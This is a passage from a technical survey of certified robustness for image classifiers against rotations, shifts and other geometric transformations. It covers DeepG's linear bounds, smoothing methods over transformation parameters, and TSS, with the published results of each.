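Balunović and colleagues prove that the bounds are *asymptotically optimal*. Let $G(w,b)$ be the average gap of a sound line over a piece, and let $(w^*,b^*)$ be the line with the smallest such gap. For every $\delta>0$ there is a number $N_\delta$ such that, with more than $N_\delta$ samples,

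$$\bigl|G(w,b)-G(w^*,b^*)\bigr|<\delta+\varepsilon$$

with high probability. The same holds for upper bounds. Roughly, a denser sample makes the average over the samples approach the true average. It also leaves the pixel curve less room to dip below the fitted line between two samples, so the necessary shift shrinks towards zero. What remains is the tolerance $\varepsilon$, which the user can make as small as desired at the price of a longer search. The words "with high probability" apply only to the tightness of the bounds, since soundness is certain.

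The theorem does not say how many samples are enough. To find out, Balunović and colleagues varied both settings for rotations of up to 2 degrees either way combined with scaling of up to 5 percent:

| Samples | Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Average distance between lower and upper bound | Certified share | Time for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
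| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

With 100 samples, making the tolerance ten times smaller raises the certified share by 42 percentage points and adds a tenth of a second. Using 10,000 samples and a far smaller tolerance then takes almost forty times as long and adds less than 2 points. By then the linear bounds are nearly as tight as they can be, so the remaining images go uncertified for other reasons.

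"Optimal" here also means only the smallest average gap for one pixel on one piece, using one lower and one upper line. The objective ignores how much the network's label depends on each pixel. A straight line also cannot follow a curve, so Batten and colleagues later used several lines per pixel.

### What the verifier gains, and why splitting remains

DeepG passes its linear bounds to DeepPoly, which can then trace each margin back through the pixels to the transformation parameter. This preserves the relationship between pixels that change together. The previous section's pair of pixels with values $t$ and $1-t$, on which a box failed, needs no splitting because both values are already linear in $t$ and their sum is computed as exactly 1.

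Real pixel curves still require splitting, because a line fits a curve well only over a limited range and the bounds inside the network also loosen as the region grows. The averaging argument of Mohapatra and colleagues applies to DeepG too, since its verifier uses linear bounds. In the released code, the user sets the number of pieces along each parameter, and the program certifies each piece separately. The number of pieces therefore still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, although DeepG can work with far fewer pieces than intervals need.

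An MNIST image has 784 pixels with two bounds each, so every piece requires 1,568 linear programs and as many searches. A CIFAR10 image, with its three colour channels, requires 6,144 of each. The reviewer who had recognised branch-and-bound feared that this would take an extreme amount of computation. They suggested accepting looser lines and splitting the attack range further only where the verifier fails. In the pixel example, a cut at $\pi/8$ would let one line follow the nearly flat first half of the curve and another the steep second half. However, every extra piece requires another run of the verifier, which is slower than computing the lines. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer accepted that this difference justifies making the lines as tight as possible first.

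### Results on ten combinations of dataset and transformation

For the main experiments, Balunović and colleagues drew 100 test images from each dataset and discarded those that the network misclassified without any transformation. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had three layers and 9,618 neurons, and the CIFAR10 networks had four layers and 45,216 neurons. Each network was trained on images randomly transformed with the same type of transformation as in the certificate. Training also included *adversarial training*, which searches for the pixel noise that harms the network most and trains on the noisy images, with projected gradient descent (PGD) as the search method.

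The comparison with intervals was fair. Balunović and colleagues extended Singh and colleagues' interval method from rotation to the other transformations, used the same pieces and verifier for both methods, and refined the intervals until they took about as long to compute as DeepG's lines. They also attacked each image with 100 random transformations from the range.

All values in the table are percentages. The attack column and the two certified shares are percentages of correctly classified images. The last column is DeepG's certified share multiplied by the clean accuracy.

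| Dataset and attack range (each ±) | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeded | Certified share, intervals | Certified share, DeepG | Certified accuracy, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 99.1 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| MNIST: shift 2 pixels in both directions | 99.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 76.3 |
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
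| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 72.0 | 71.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST: scaling 20% | 91.4 | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 | 64.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST: rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 87.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST: scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 87.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR10: rotation 10° | 71.2 | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 | 62.5 |
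| CIFAR10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 68.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 39.8 |

Interval bounds work best with one parameter and almost always fail with more. They certified no images against shifts in two directions, while DeepG certified 77 percent. Both methods used the same splitting and similar computing time, so the gap comes from the bounds themselves.

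The certified shares make the CIFAR10 results look better than they are because they count only images that the network classifies correctly before any transformation. For rotation, the share is 87.8 percent on both MNIST and CIFAR10, but the CIFAR10 network misclassifies more than a quarter of the unrotated images. Its certified accuracy is only 62.5 percent, compared with 87.0 percent on MNIST, even though its rotation range is only one third as wide. Two of the CIFAR10 networks have a certified accuracy below 40 percent, even though their attack ranges extend to at most 1 or 2 degrees and 1 or 2 percent.

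For the CIFAR10 rotation, the percentages correspond to 74 correctly classified images. DeepG certified 65 of them and the attack succeeded on 8, so a better verifier could have certified at most one more image for this network. For the four-parameter MNIST combination, DeepG certified only 34 percent and the attack found no failures, which leaves two thirds of the images undecided. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from loose bounds, because a hundred random points are a sparse sample of a four-dimensional range and the attack may have missed failures.

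### Linear bounds for each operation

Balunović and colleagues built a stronger baseline to test whether the advantage over intervals came from bounding the whole transformation at once or merely from using lines instead of constants. They extended DeepPoly with hand-made linear bounds for addition and multiplication and applied them to the transformation step by step. The polyhedra method was the natural candidate because it can keep any linear relation between variables, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and every pixel adds one.

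For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, intervals certified no images, the stepwise linear bounds certified 14 percent, and DeepG certified 90 percent. For scaling of up to 4 percent, the figures were 0, 23 and 75 percent, and for shearing of up to 10 percent they were 0, 12 and 38 percent. Linear bounds help even when applied one operation at a time, but most of the improvement comes from treating the transformation as a whole. The shearing result also shows that DeepG can leave most images uncertified even when the transformation has only one parameter, if the range is wide enough.

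### The effect of training

The number of images DeepG can certify also depends on how the network was trained. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in six ways and tried to certify shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions. *Augmentation* means shifting the training images at random by up to 4 pixels. DiffAI, a provable defence against pixel noise, trains the network to keep the same label throughout bounds computed on its output. All values are percentages, and the last column is the share of images that were neither certified by DeepG nor misclassified under the attack.

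| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeded | Certified share, intervals | Certified share, DeepG | Undecided with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| PGD | 98.9 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 34.3 |
| DiffAI | 98.4 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 22.0 |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 |

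Augmentation cuts the attack's success from 52 to 4 percent, but half of the images remain undecided. The network appears to handle real shifts well, but the verifier cannot prove it for them. PGD alone has little effect on the attack, consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that training against noise does not reliably protect against shifts. Adding PGD to augmentation raises the certified share from 46.5 to 77 percent. Balunović and colleagues explain this gain by noting that the extra images enclosed between DeepG's lines look like shifted images with some noise added, so a network that tolerates noise is more likely to label them correctly too.

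Intervals are useful only when the network is trained with DiffAI and augmentation, where they certify 42 percent of images. DeepG certifies 66 percent on that network, 11 points less than on the one trained with PGD and augmentation. With about 100 images per network, this 11-point difference could partly be chance. The effect on intervals is too large to be explained that way, and it means training can make up for a good deal of looseness in the bounds.

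### Residual networks

The networks in these experiments were small even for 2019. To test DeepG on larger ones, Balunović and colleagues certified two residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, against rotations of CIFAR10 images by up to 2 degrees in either direction. ResNet-Tiny has 312,000 neurons and was trained with PGD, while ResNet-18 has 558,000 and was trained with DiffAI.

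| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified share, intervals | Certified share, DeepG | Certified accuracy, DeepG | Verifier time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 528 s |
| ResNet-18 | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 33.0% | 1,652 s |

On ResNet-Tiny, nearly all of the certificates depend on DeepG's linear bounds. On ResNet-18 the bounds add little, because DiffAI training had made the network easy to certify with intervals. That network also labels fewer than half of the images correctly. The attack range is small too. A rotation of 2 degrees moves even the corners of a CIFAR10 image by less than 0.8 pixels.

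Computing the lines took 25 seconds on average, so the verifier took up almost all of the time. It ran on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics card. At 528 seconds per image, checking every CIFAR10 test image that ResNet-Tiny classified correctly would have taken 51 days on one such card.

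## Adding random noise to the angle, 2020

DeepG's verifier has to bound every neuron, so it cannot handle the large networks used on ImageNet. *Randomized smoothing*, which certifies a network's majority vote under random noise, needs no verifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved, for noise added to the pixels, the guarantee that later work builds on. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) added the noise to the transformation parameter instead. Baader and Vechev had also worked on DeepG.

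### The vote and its radius

Let $f$ be the base network and $x$ an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, and their smoothed classifier returns the most probable label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\bigr),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every image closer to $x$ than

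$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A standard normal variable falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28.

The formula comes from the worst case. With two labels, the classifier most vulnerable to a given change in the image has a straight boundary perpendicular to that change, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. Moving the image by exactly that distance puts half of its noisy copies on the wrong side. Every other classifier with the same vote tolerates a change at least as large, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network. It is also the best possible guarantee based on the vote alone.

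On ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1, this gave a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a distance of 0.5 and 12 percent at a distance of 3. These distances, like those in other certificates for pixel changes, are far too small to cover geometric transformations. In a greyscale image, moving a single black-and-white edge 224 pixels high by one pixel changes the image by a distance of about 15.

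### From pixels to angles

Fischer and colleagues instead rotate copies of the image by random angles $\beta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and take a vote over the base network's predictions. They prove that the same formula gives a radius in degrees, provided the transformation is *composable*, meaning that applying parameter $a$ and then $b$ is the same as applying $a+b$ once. With $\sigma$ = 30 degrees and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 30/2 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 38 degrees.

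The proof works because an attacker's rotation only shifts the centre of the noise. If the attacker turns the image by $\gamma$, a further random turn by $\beta$ gives the original image turned by $\beta+\gamma$, so how far the pixels move no longer matters. In the worst case, the base network is right at every total angle below 38 degrees and wrong at every angle above. For the unrotated image, 90 percent of the random angles are below 38 degrees. After an attack of 38 degrees, only half of the total angles are, so the correct class loses its majority.

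For shifts, the radius is a length in the plane of horizontal and vertical shifts, so the certificate covers a disc. To cover the whole square of shifts up to 2 pixels in each direction, as DeepG does, the radius must be at least 2.83 pixels, the distance from the square's centre to its corner. Fischer and colleagues note that the theorem often does not apply to combinations such as a rotation followed by a shift, because their parameters do not simply add.

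### What a finite number of votes can prove

The true vote shares are unknown, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimate them in two steps. They use a small sample, 100 noisy copies in their experiments, to guess which label has the largest share. They then use a fresh sample of 100,000 copies to compute a lower limit for that label's probability at a chosen confidence level, and set $p_B=1-p_A$. The program abstains if the lower limit is one half or less. At their confidence level of 99.9 percent, the risk of returning a false radius is at most one in a thousand per image.

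Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, although the program abstained on 12 percent of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1 percent.

Even a unanimous vote proves only so much. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower limit at confidence $1-\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius cannot exceed

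$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\alpha^{1/n}\bigr).$$

For 10,000 votes and 99.9 percent confidence, the lower limit is 0.99931 and the largest radius is about 3.2 times the noise level, or 96 degrees for a noise level of 30 degrees. With 100,000 votes, the factor rises only to about 3.8. More noise increases the largest radius but makes the copies harder to classify.

### Why resampled rotations do not compose

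Two rotations of the plane combine into a single rotation, but this does not hold for a pixel grid, because every rotation resamples the image. The same problem occurs in one dimension when shifting a row of black pixels with one white pixel, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Shifting it half a pixel to the right averages neighbouring values and leaves two grey pixels of 0.5. Shifting it half a pixel back to the left averages again and gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The two shifts add up to zero, but the white pixel is now spread over three grey ones.

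Write $T_\gamma(x)$ for the image $x$ rotated by $\gamma$ and resampled. The *interpolation error* of Fischer and colleagues is the distance between the image after two rotations and the image after a single rotation by the sum of the angles:

$$\bigl\|\,T_\beta(T_\gamma(x))-T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)\,\bigr\|_2 .$$

In the example with the white pixel, it is $\sqrt{0.25^2+0.5^2+0.25^2}$, or about 0.61. Fischer and colleagues also include the error from rounding pixel values to 8 bits.

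The error also undermines a common use of certificates. With pixel noise, a user who receives a possibly altered image can certify a ball around it, which contains the original if the ball is large enough. A certificate for further rotations of a received image does not cover the original, because rotating the received image back does not restore the original.

### BaseSPT: voting without a proof

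The simplest of the three methods ignores the interpolation error. Fischer and colleagues call it BaseSPT, after "smoothing" and "parameterized transformations", and offer it as a heuristic. They applied it to ordinary networks, with 1,000 random transformations per vote and noise as large as the attack range. For each test image, the attack tried 100 random transformations and kept the one with the highest loss. Accuracies are percentages:

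| Dataset and attack range (each ±) | Base network, clean | Base network, attacked | Vote, attacked | Time per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99 | 73 | 99 | 1.0 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotation 30° | 91 | 13 | 87 | 8.0 s |
| CIFAR10, rotation 30° | 91 | 26 | 85 | 1.0 s |
| GTSRB, rotation 30° | 91 | 30 | 88 | 8.0 s |
| ImageNet, rotation 30° | 76 | 56 | 76 | 5.4 s |
| MNIST, shift 4 pixels | 99 | 3 | 53 | 0.9 s |
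| Fashion-MNIST, shift 4 pixels | 91 | 10 | 50 | 6.1 s |
| CIFAR10, shift 4 pixels | 91 | 44 | 79 | 1.0 s |
| GTSRB, shift 4 pixels | 91 | 30 | 63 | 5.2 s |
| ImageNet, shift 20 pixels | 76 | 65 | 75 | 6.7 s |

Voting recovers most of the accuracy lost to rotation and needs no retraining. However, the attack appears to have targeted the base network, so an attacker who searched for angles that split the vote might reduce accuracy further.

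Fischer and colleagues also tested whether the radius formula holds when its assumption fails. They computed a radius for each of 30 images and then tried random transformations within it. On CIFAR10, 14 of the 30 images had a violation under rotation, and 14 had one under shifts. The other datasets had at most one each. In a variant of the test with blackened corners, they replaced each pair of rotations with a single rotation by the summed angle, and all violations disappeared. This showed that resampling was the cause, so a real certificate has to account for it.

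### An inner vote that absorbs the error

The repair uses smoothing twice. Suppose the interpolation error is at most $E$, and an *inner classifier* keeps its label under any pixel change of size up to $E$. Then the inner classifier gives the same label to $T_\beta(T_\gamma(x))$ and $T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)$. Its labels are the same as if the rotations composed exactly, so the theorem for angles applies.

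Fischer and colleagues build the inner classifier with ordinary pixel smoothing. For each random rotation, they add pixel noise to thousands of copies of the rotated image and take an inner vote. The rotation counts in favour of a label only if the inner vote certifies that label with a radius of at least $E$. An abstention or a smaller radius counts against the label.

The bound on the error may also fail for a small share $\rho$ of the random angles. The certificate allows for this by subtracting $\rho$ from $p_A$ and adding it to $p_B$. In the example with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, a $\rho$ of 0.01 reduces the radius from 38.4 to 36.8 degrees.

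Nested voting takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, 200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies of each require 2 million runs of the network for one image. On ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues used only 50 rotations with 2,500 copies of each, or 125,000 runs. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) listed the number of samples among the weaknesses that the method inherits from randomized smoothing.

The number of samples also limits the distance the inner vote can certify. With pixel noise of 0.5 and 2,500 copies, that distance is only about 1.34 at the confidence used, even if every copy gets the same label. This would explain why Fischer and colleagues raised the noise to 0.55 when they needed to tolerate an error of 1.35.

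Raw photographs have interpolation errors far beyond such limits, so two preprocessing steps are necessary. A *vignette* blackens everything outside a circle, which prevents rotation from moving content into or out of the frame. A Gaussian blur then removes much of the fine detail in which interpolation errors concentrate. The largest errors observed were:

| Preprocessing | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
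|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Vignette only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Neither | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |

Another NeurIPS reviewer complained of "many tricks" and asked for results without them. The table suggests there would have been no ImageNet results without them. The vignette changes nothing on MNIST, where the images already have black corners. On a square photograph, the largest circle that fits leaves out about a fifth of the picture. The vignette also doesn't help every certification method. When Fischer and colleagues added it to DeepG, the number of certified CIFAR10 images fell from 65 to 32 out of 100.

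### DistSPT: a promise about a random image

DistSPT estimates $E$ in advance from a collection of images. Fischer and colleagues use interval arithmetic and splitting to bound the error over the whole attack range for 1,000 images and random noise angles. They pick an $E$ slightly above the errors they found. To test this $E$, they draw 8,000 noise angles for each of 1,000 images and check whether the error stays below $E$ for at least 99.9 percent of the angles. The number of images that pass gives a lower limit $q_E$, at 99.9 percent confidence, on the share of all images for which the bound holds.

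The certificate is therefore probabilistic in two ways. For a random image from the same source, the error bound holds with a probability of at least $q_E$. If the bound holds, the vote supports the certificate with 99 percent confidence. An unusual image, such as one with fine stripes, may have a larger error, and this would not show in the vote. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the guarantee has to hold over an entire unknown data distribution, but still found the measure informative.

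The results below come from a corrected version of the paper. The columns from 0° to 30° give certified accuracy, as a percentage of all images, for rotations of up to the column's angle in either direction. At 0°, the smoothed classifier only has to classify the unrotated image correctly. Restricted ImageNet is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset (rotations per vote) | $E$ | $q_E$ | Base network, clean | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | Time per image |
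|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (200) | 0.45 | 99% | 98 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 85 | 22 s |
| CIFAR10 (50) | 0.55 | 99% | 56 | 31 | 28 | 25 | 19 | 90 s |
| CIFAR10 (200) | 0.55 | 99% | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 25 | 351 s |
| Restricted ImageNet (50) | 1.20 | 97% | 78 | 74 | 72 | 68 | 61 | 101 s |
| Restricted ImageNet (50) | 1.35 | 99% | 78 | 64 | 62 | 56 | 50 | 100 s |
| ImageNet (50) | 0.95 | 75% | 38 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 100 s |
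| ImageNet (50) | 1.20 | 97% | 38 | 23 | 19 | 13 | 9 | 101 s |
| ImageNet (50) | 1.35 | 99% | 38 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 100 s |

On ImageNet, raising $q_E$ from 75 to 99 percent halves the certified accuracy at 30 degrees, because the inner classifier has to tolerate more pixel noise. But most of the loss comes from the base network, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand noise and rotation. Its clean accuracy is 38 percent, compared with 76 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the BaseSPT test. Training the base network took about 2.5 hours per pass through the data on six graphics cards, or more than nine days for all 90 passes. Results are much better on Restricted ImageNet, which uses photographs of the same size, so Fischer and colleagues conclude that the limit is the base network's robustness rather than the image size.

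The number of rotations also limits the angle that can be certified. With 50 votes and noise of 30 degrees, certifying 30 degrees allows at most one dissenting vote. With 200 votes on MNIST, the largest certifiable angle is about 57 degrees, and at least half of the correctly classified images reached it. With bicubic interpolation, a smoother rule that uses more neighbouring pixels, the error bound for a $q_E$ of 99 percent rises only to 0.5 on MNIST but doubles to 1.10 on CIFAR10 and reaches 2.50 on ImageNet, which is too large for the inner classifier.

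Fischer and colleagues also ran a variant that estimates a separate $E$ for each test image. Most images have smaller errors than the worst in the collection, so the inner vote usually needs to tolerate less error. Like DeepG, this variant needs the untransformed image, so it can measure the classifier's robustness on a test set but cannot certify a new image that may already have been rotated.

| Dataset and attack range (rotations per vote) | Average $E$ | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | Time per image |
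|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° (200) | 0.34 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 74 s |
| CIFAR10, ±30° (50) | 0.34 | 35 | 30 | 27 | 22 | 174 s |
| CIFAR10, ±10° (50) | 0.34 | 43 | 37 | – | – | 144 s |
| ImageNet, ±30° (50) | 0.86 | 31 | 25 | 17 | 11 | 866 s |
| ImageNet, ±30° (200) | 0.86 | 32 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 1,163 s |

On MNIST, the 90 percent at 30 degrees is close to DeepG's certified accuracy of 87.0 percent. On CIFAR10, DeepG certifies far more images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, 62.5 percent against 37 percent, and its guarantee is deterministic. For MNIST shifts, the variant certified 82 percent of images out to a radius of 2 pixels. DeepG certified 76.3 percent over a larger region, the square of shifts up to 2 pixels along each axis, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

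### The figure of 73 percent

In the NeurIPS version, Fischer and colleagues reported as their main result a provable accuracy of 73 percent on Restricted ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. This is a DistSPT result, so it holds for random images, not for every image. The figure also seems higher than the share of images certified for the full range. It matches the accuracy on unrotated images, and a quarter of the certified radii in the accompanying results were about 12 degrees or less, so at most 55 percent of all test images had a radius of 30 degrees.

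Maurice Weber and Linyi Li, two of the developers of TSS, later told Fischer and colleagues about a bug that had affected these experiments. The corrected figures for Restricted ImageNet are 74 percent without rotation and 61 percent for the full 30 degrees, with a $q_E$ of 97 percent. The correction was larger on CIFAR10, where accuracy without rotation fell from 54 to 31 percent, although the networks and settings also changed.

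For both ImageNet datasets, bounding the error over every attack angle took too long because the photographs are large, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error at 10 random angles instead. An attacker may find an angle with a larger error, so these certificates formally cover only attacks that pick angles at random. Li and colleagues' method, TSS, also bounds the error between sampled angles. They report 30.4 percent on full ImageNet against any rotation in the same range, compared with 16 percent for DistSPT.

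### IndivSPT: a promise about the image received

IndivSPT starts from an image $x'$ that someone may already have rotated by an unknown angle within the attack range. It aims to prove that the smoothed classifier gives $x'$ the same label as the original image $x$, which is also unknown. The proof needs an error bound for $x$, so the method first computes limits on the value that each pixel of $x$ could have had.

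Each pixel of the received image is a weighted average of four original pixels. Let $p'$ be its value, $p$ one of the four originals and $w$ the weight of $p$. The other three lie somewhere between 0 and 1, so

$$\frac{p'-(1-w)}{w}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{p'}{w}.$$

If $p'$ is 0.9 and $w$ is 0.4, the original pixel is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75. The upper limit of 2.25 has no effect because no pixel exceeds 1. If $w$ is only 0.1, the lower limit drops to zero, and the received pixel doesn't narrow the range of possible values for this original pixel.

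The angle is uncertain, so the source point of a received pixel may lie anywhere in a small rectangle. The program uses the corner farthest from the original pixel, where $w$ is smallest and the limits are widest, which keeps them sound. If the rectangle extends over several grid squares, the program computes limits for each square and joins them. Several received pixels usually depend on the same original pixel, and its value must satisfy all of their limits, so the program keeps only the overlap. It does this separately for small pieces of the attack range. If one received pixel requires the original pixel to be at least 0.75 and another requires it to be at most 0.6, no value satisfies both, and the program discards that piece.

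A second round then replaces the range from 0 to 1 for the neighbouring pixels with the limits just found, which tightens the result. Fischer and colleagues use ten rounds, though the first few bring most of the gain. For each random angle $\beta$, interval arithmetic then bounds the distance between $T_\beta(x')$, which the program can compute, and $T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)$ for every remaining original $x$ and angle $\gamma$. This gives an error bound for this particular image, and the nested vote proceeds as before. The inverse computation is sound, but the certificate remains probabilistic because both the vote and the share of noise angles within the bound are estimated from samples.

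On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues attacked images with rotations of up to 10 degrees, again keeping the worst of 100. The smoothed classifier was right on 82 percent of the attacked images, and for 81 percent, IndivSPT certified that the label matched the original image's. For each image, bounding the error took 0.26 seconds and the votes took 25 seconds. For shifts of up to 1 pixel horizontally and vertically, the classifier was right on 75 percent and IndivSPT certified 59 percent. The bound took 14 seconds and the votes took 20. These certificates required a radius of 1 pixel, which does not cover the full attack range because diagonal shifts can be up to 1.41 pixels long.

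DistSPT can also certify a received image, but with a weaker guarantee. On MNIST, it correctly certified 91 of 100 images under attacks of up to 30 degrees, three times IndivSPT's range. On ImageNet, the limits on the original pixels are so wide that the error bound is about 40, while Fischer and colleagues think the inner classifier could handle at most 2.

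## TSS: smoothing with a bound on the gaps between sampled angles, 2021

The interpolation error that made IndivSPT fail on ImageNet comes from rotating an image twice, once by the attacker's angle and once by a random one. TSS (Transformation-Specific Smoothing), which Li and colleagues presented at the security conference CCS in 2021, avoids the second rotation. They add noise to the transformation parameter only where two transformations combine into one. For rotation and scaling, they add noise to the pixels instead. They certify a small region around each of several hundred rotated images and prove that these regions together cover every angle.

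### Transformations that combine into one

Li and colleagues call a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. If $T_\alpha(x)$ is the image $x$ transformed with parameter $\alpha$, there must be a function $\gamma_\alpha$ such that

$$T_\beta(T_\alpha(x))=T_{\gamma_\alpha(\beta)}(x)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } \beta.$$

The function $\gamma_\alpha$ must also be smooth and map different parameters to different values, so that the distribution of the noise $\beta$ determines the distribution of $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)$. Composable transformations, for which $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha+\beta$, are a special case.

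A change of brightness and contrast is resolvable but not composable. It turns a pixel value $x$ into $e^k(x+b)$. Applying $(k_1,b_1)$ and then $(k_2,b_2)$ gives

$$e^{k_1+k_2}\bigl(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\bigr),$$

which is a single change of the same kind, but the two brightness terms do not simply add. If the first change doubles the contrast, the second brightness term counts only half.

For resolvable transformations, TSS extends the smoothing theorem to non-Gaussian noise. This helps with blur, whose parameter cannot be negative. In experiments at equal variance, exponential noise gave a larger average certified range of blur than uniform noise or Gaussian noise folded to positive values.

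Shifts belong to this class only if they move the image by whole pixels and use a suitable padding rule. Li and colleagues round every shift to whole pixels because half-pixel shifts blur the image and do not combine exactly. Black padding is unsuitable. With it, a row of pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 moved one place to the right becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, and moving it back gives 1, 2, 3, 0. No single shift of the original row produces this result, because the 4 was lost when it left the frame.

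Li and colleagues therefore use reflection padding, which mirrors the image at its edge, and state that shifts then add up. Taken literally, mirroring does not achieve this either. The row 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 2, 1, 2, 3 and, after the return shift, 1, 2, 3, 2, so the 4 is still missing. Shifts add up exactly if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, or if the second shift can still use the whole original image. A classifier that receives only the cropped image has no access to the original, so the TSS certificates for shifts depend on an assumption that ordinary cropped images do not meet.

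Under that assumption, the certificate works as in the previous section, with random shifts and a radius in pixels. On ImageNet, the goal was to certify predictions against any shift of up to 100 pixels. Even if all 100,000 randomly shifted copies of an image get the same label, the certified radius is at most 3.8 times the noise level. Noise of 20 pixels can therefore certify shifts of no more than 76 pixels, so the certified accuracy was zero. It was 50.0 percent with noise of 30 pixels and 55.4 percent with noise of 40 pixels.

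### Rotation: noise on the pixels, not on the angle

Rotation is not resolvable, because every rotation resamples the image. Li and colleagues place it in a wider class, the *differentially resolvable* transformations. In this class, some resolvable transformation $\psi$ leads from the image at one parameter to the image at any other:

$$T_\alpha(x)=\psi\bigl(T_\beta(x),\,\delta\bigr),$$

where $\delta$ may depend on the image and on both parameters. For rotation and scaling, $\psi$ simply adds a pattern of pixel changes, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two images.

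Any transformation whose pixel curves are continuous, or have finitely many jumps, belongs to this class. But *GSmooth* (2022), another smoothing method, describes TSS as limited to simple transformations that are easy to analyse. In practice, certifying a new transformation also requires someone to find a computable limit on the size of $\delta$, as Li and colleagues did for rotation and scaling.

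The smoothed classifier for rotation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel and takes a vote. It never rotates anything. Only the certification program does, in four steps:

1. It chooses $N$ evenly spaced angles $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$ that cover the attack range, including both ends, and rotates the original image by each of them.
2. For each rotated image, it takes a vote over noisy copies. If the true label has a probability of at least $p_A^{(i)}$, that label is safe within a pixel distance of $R_i=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A^{(i)})$.
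3. It computes an upper limit on the distance from the image at any angle in the range to the nearest of the $N$ rotated images.
4. It issues a certificate if the true label wins every vote and this limit is below the smallest radius.

For an attack range $[a,b]$, the condition is

$$\max_{a\le\alpha\le b}\;\min_{1\le i\le N}\bigl\|T_\alpha(x)-T_{\alpha_i}(x)\bigr\|_2\;<\;\min_{1\le i\le N}R_i .$$

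The rotated images form a curve in the space of all images, and the program covers this curve with overlapping balls. The centre of each ball has the right label, and the label cannot change inside a ball, so every rotated image has the right label.

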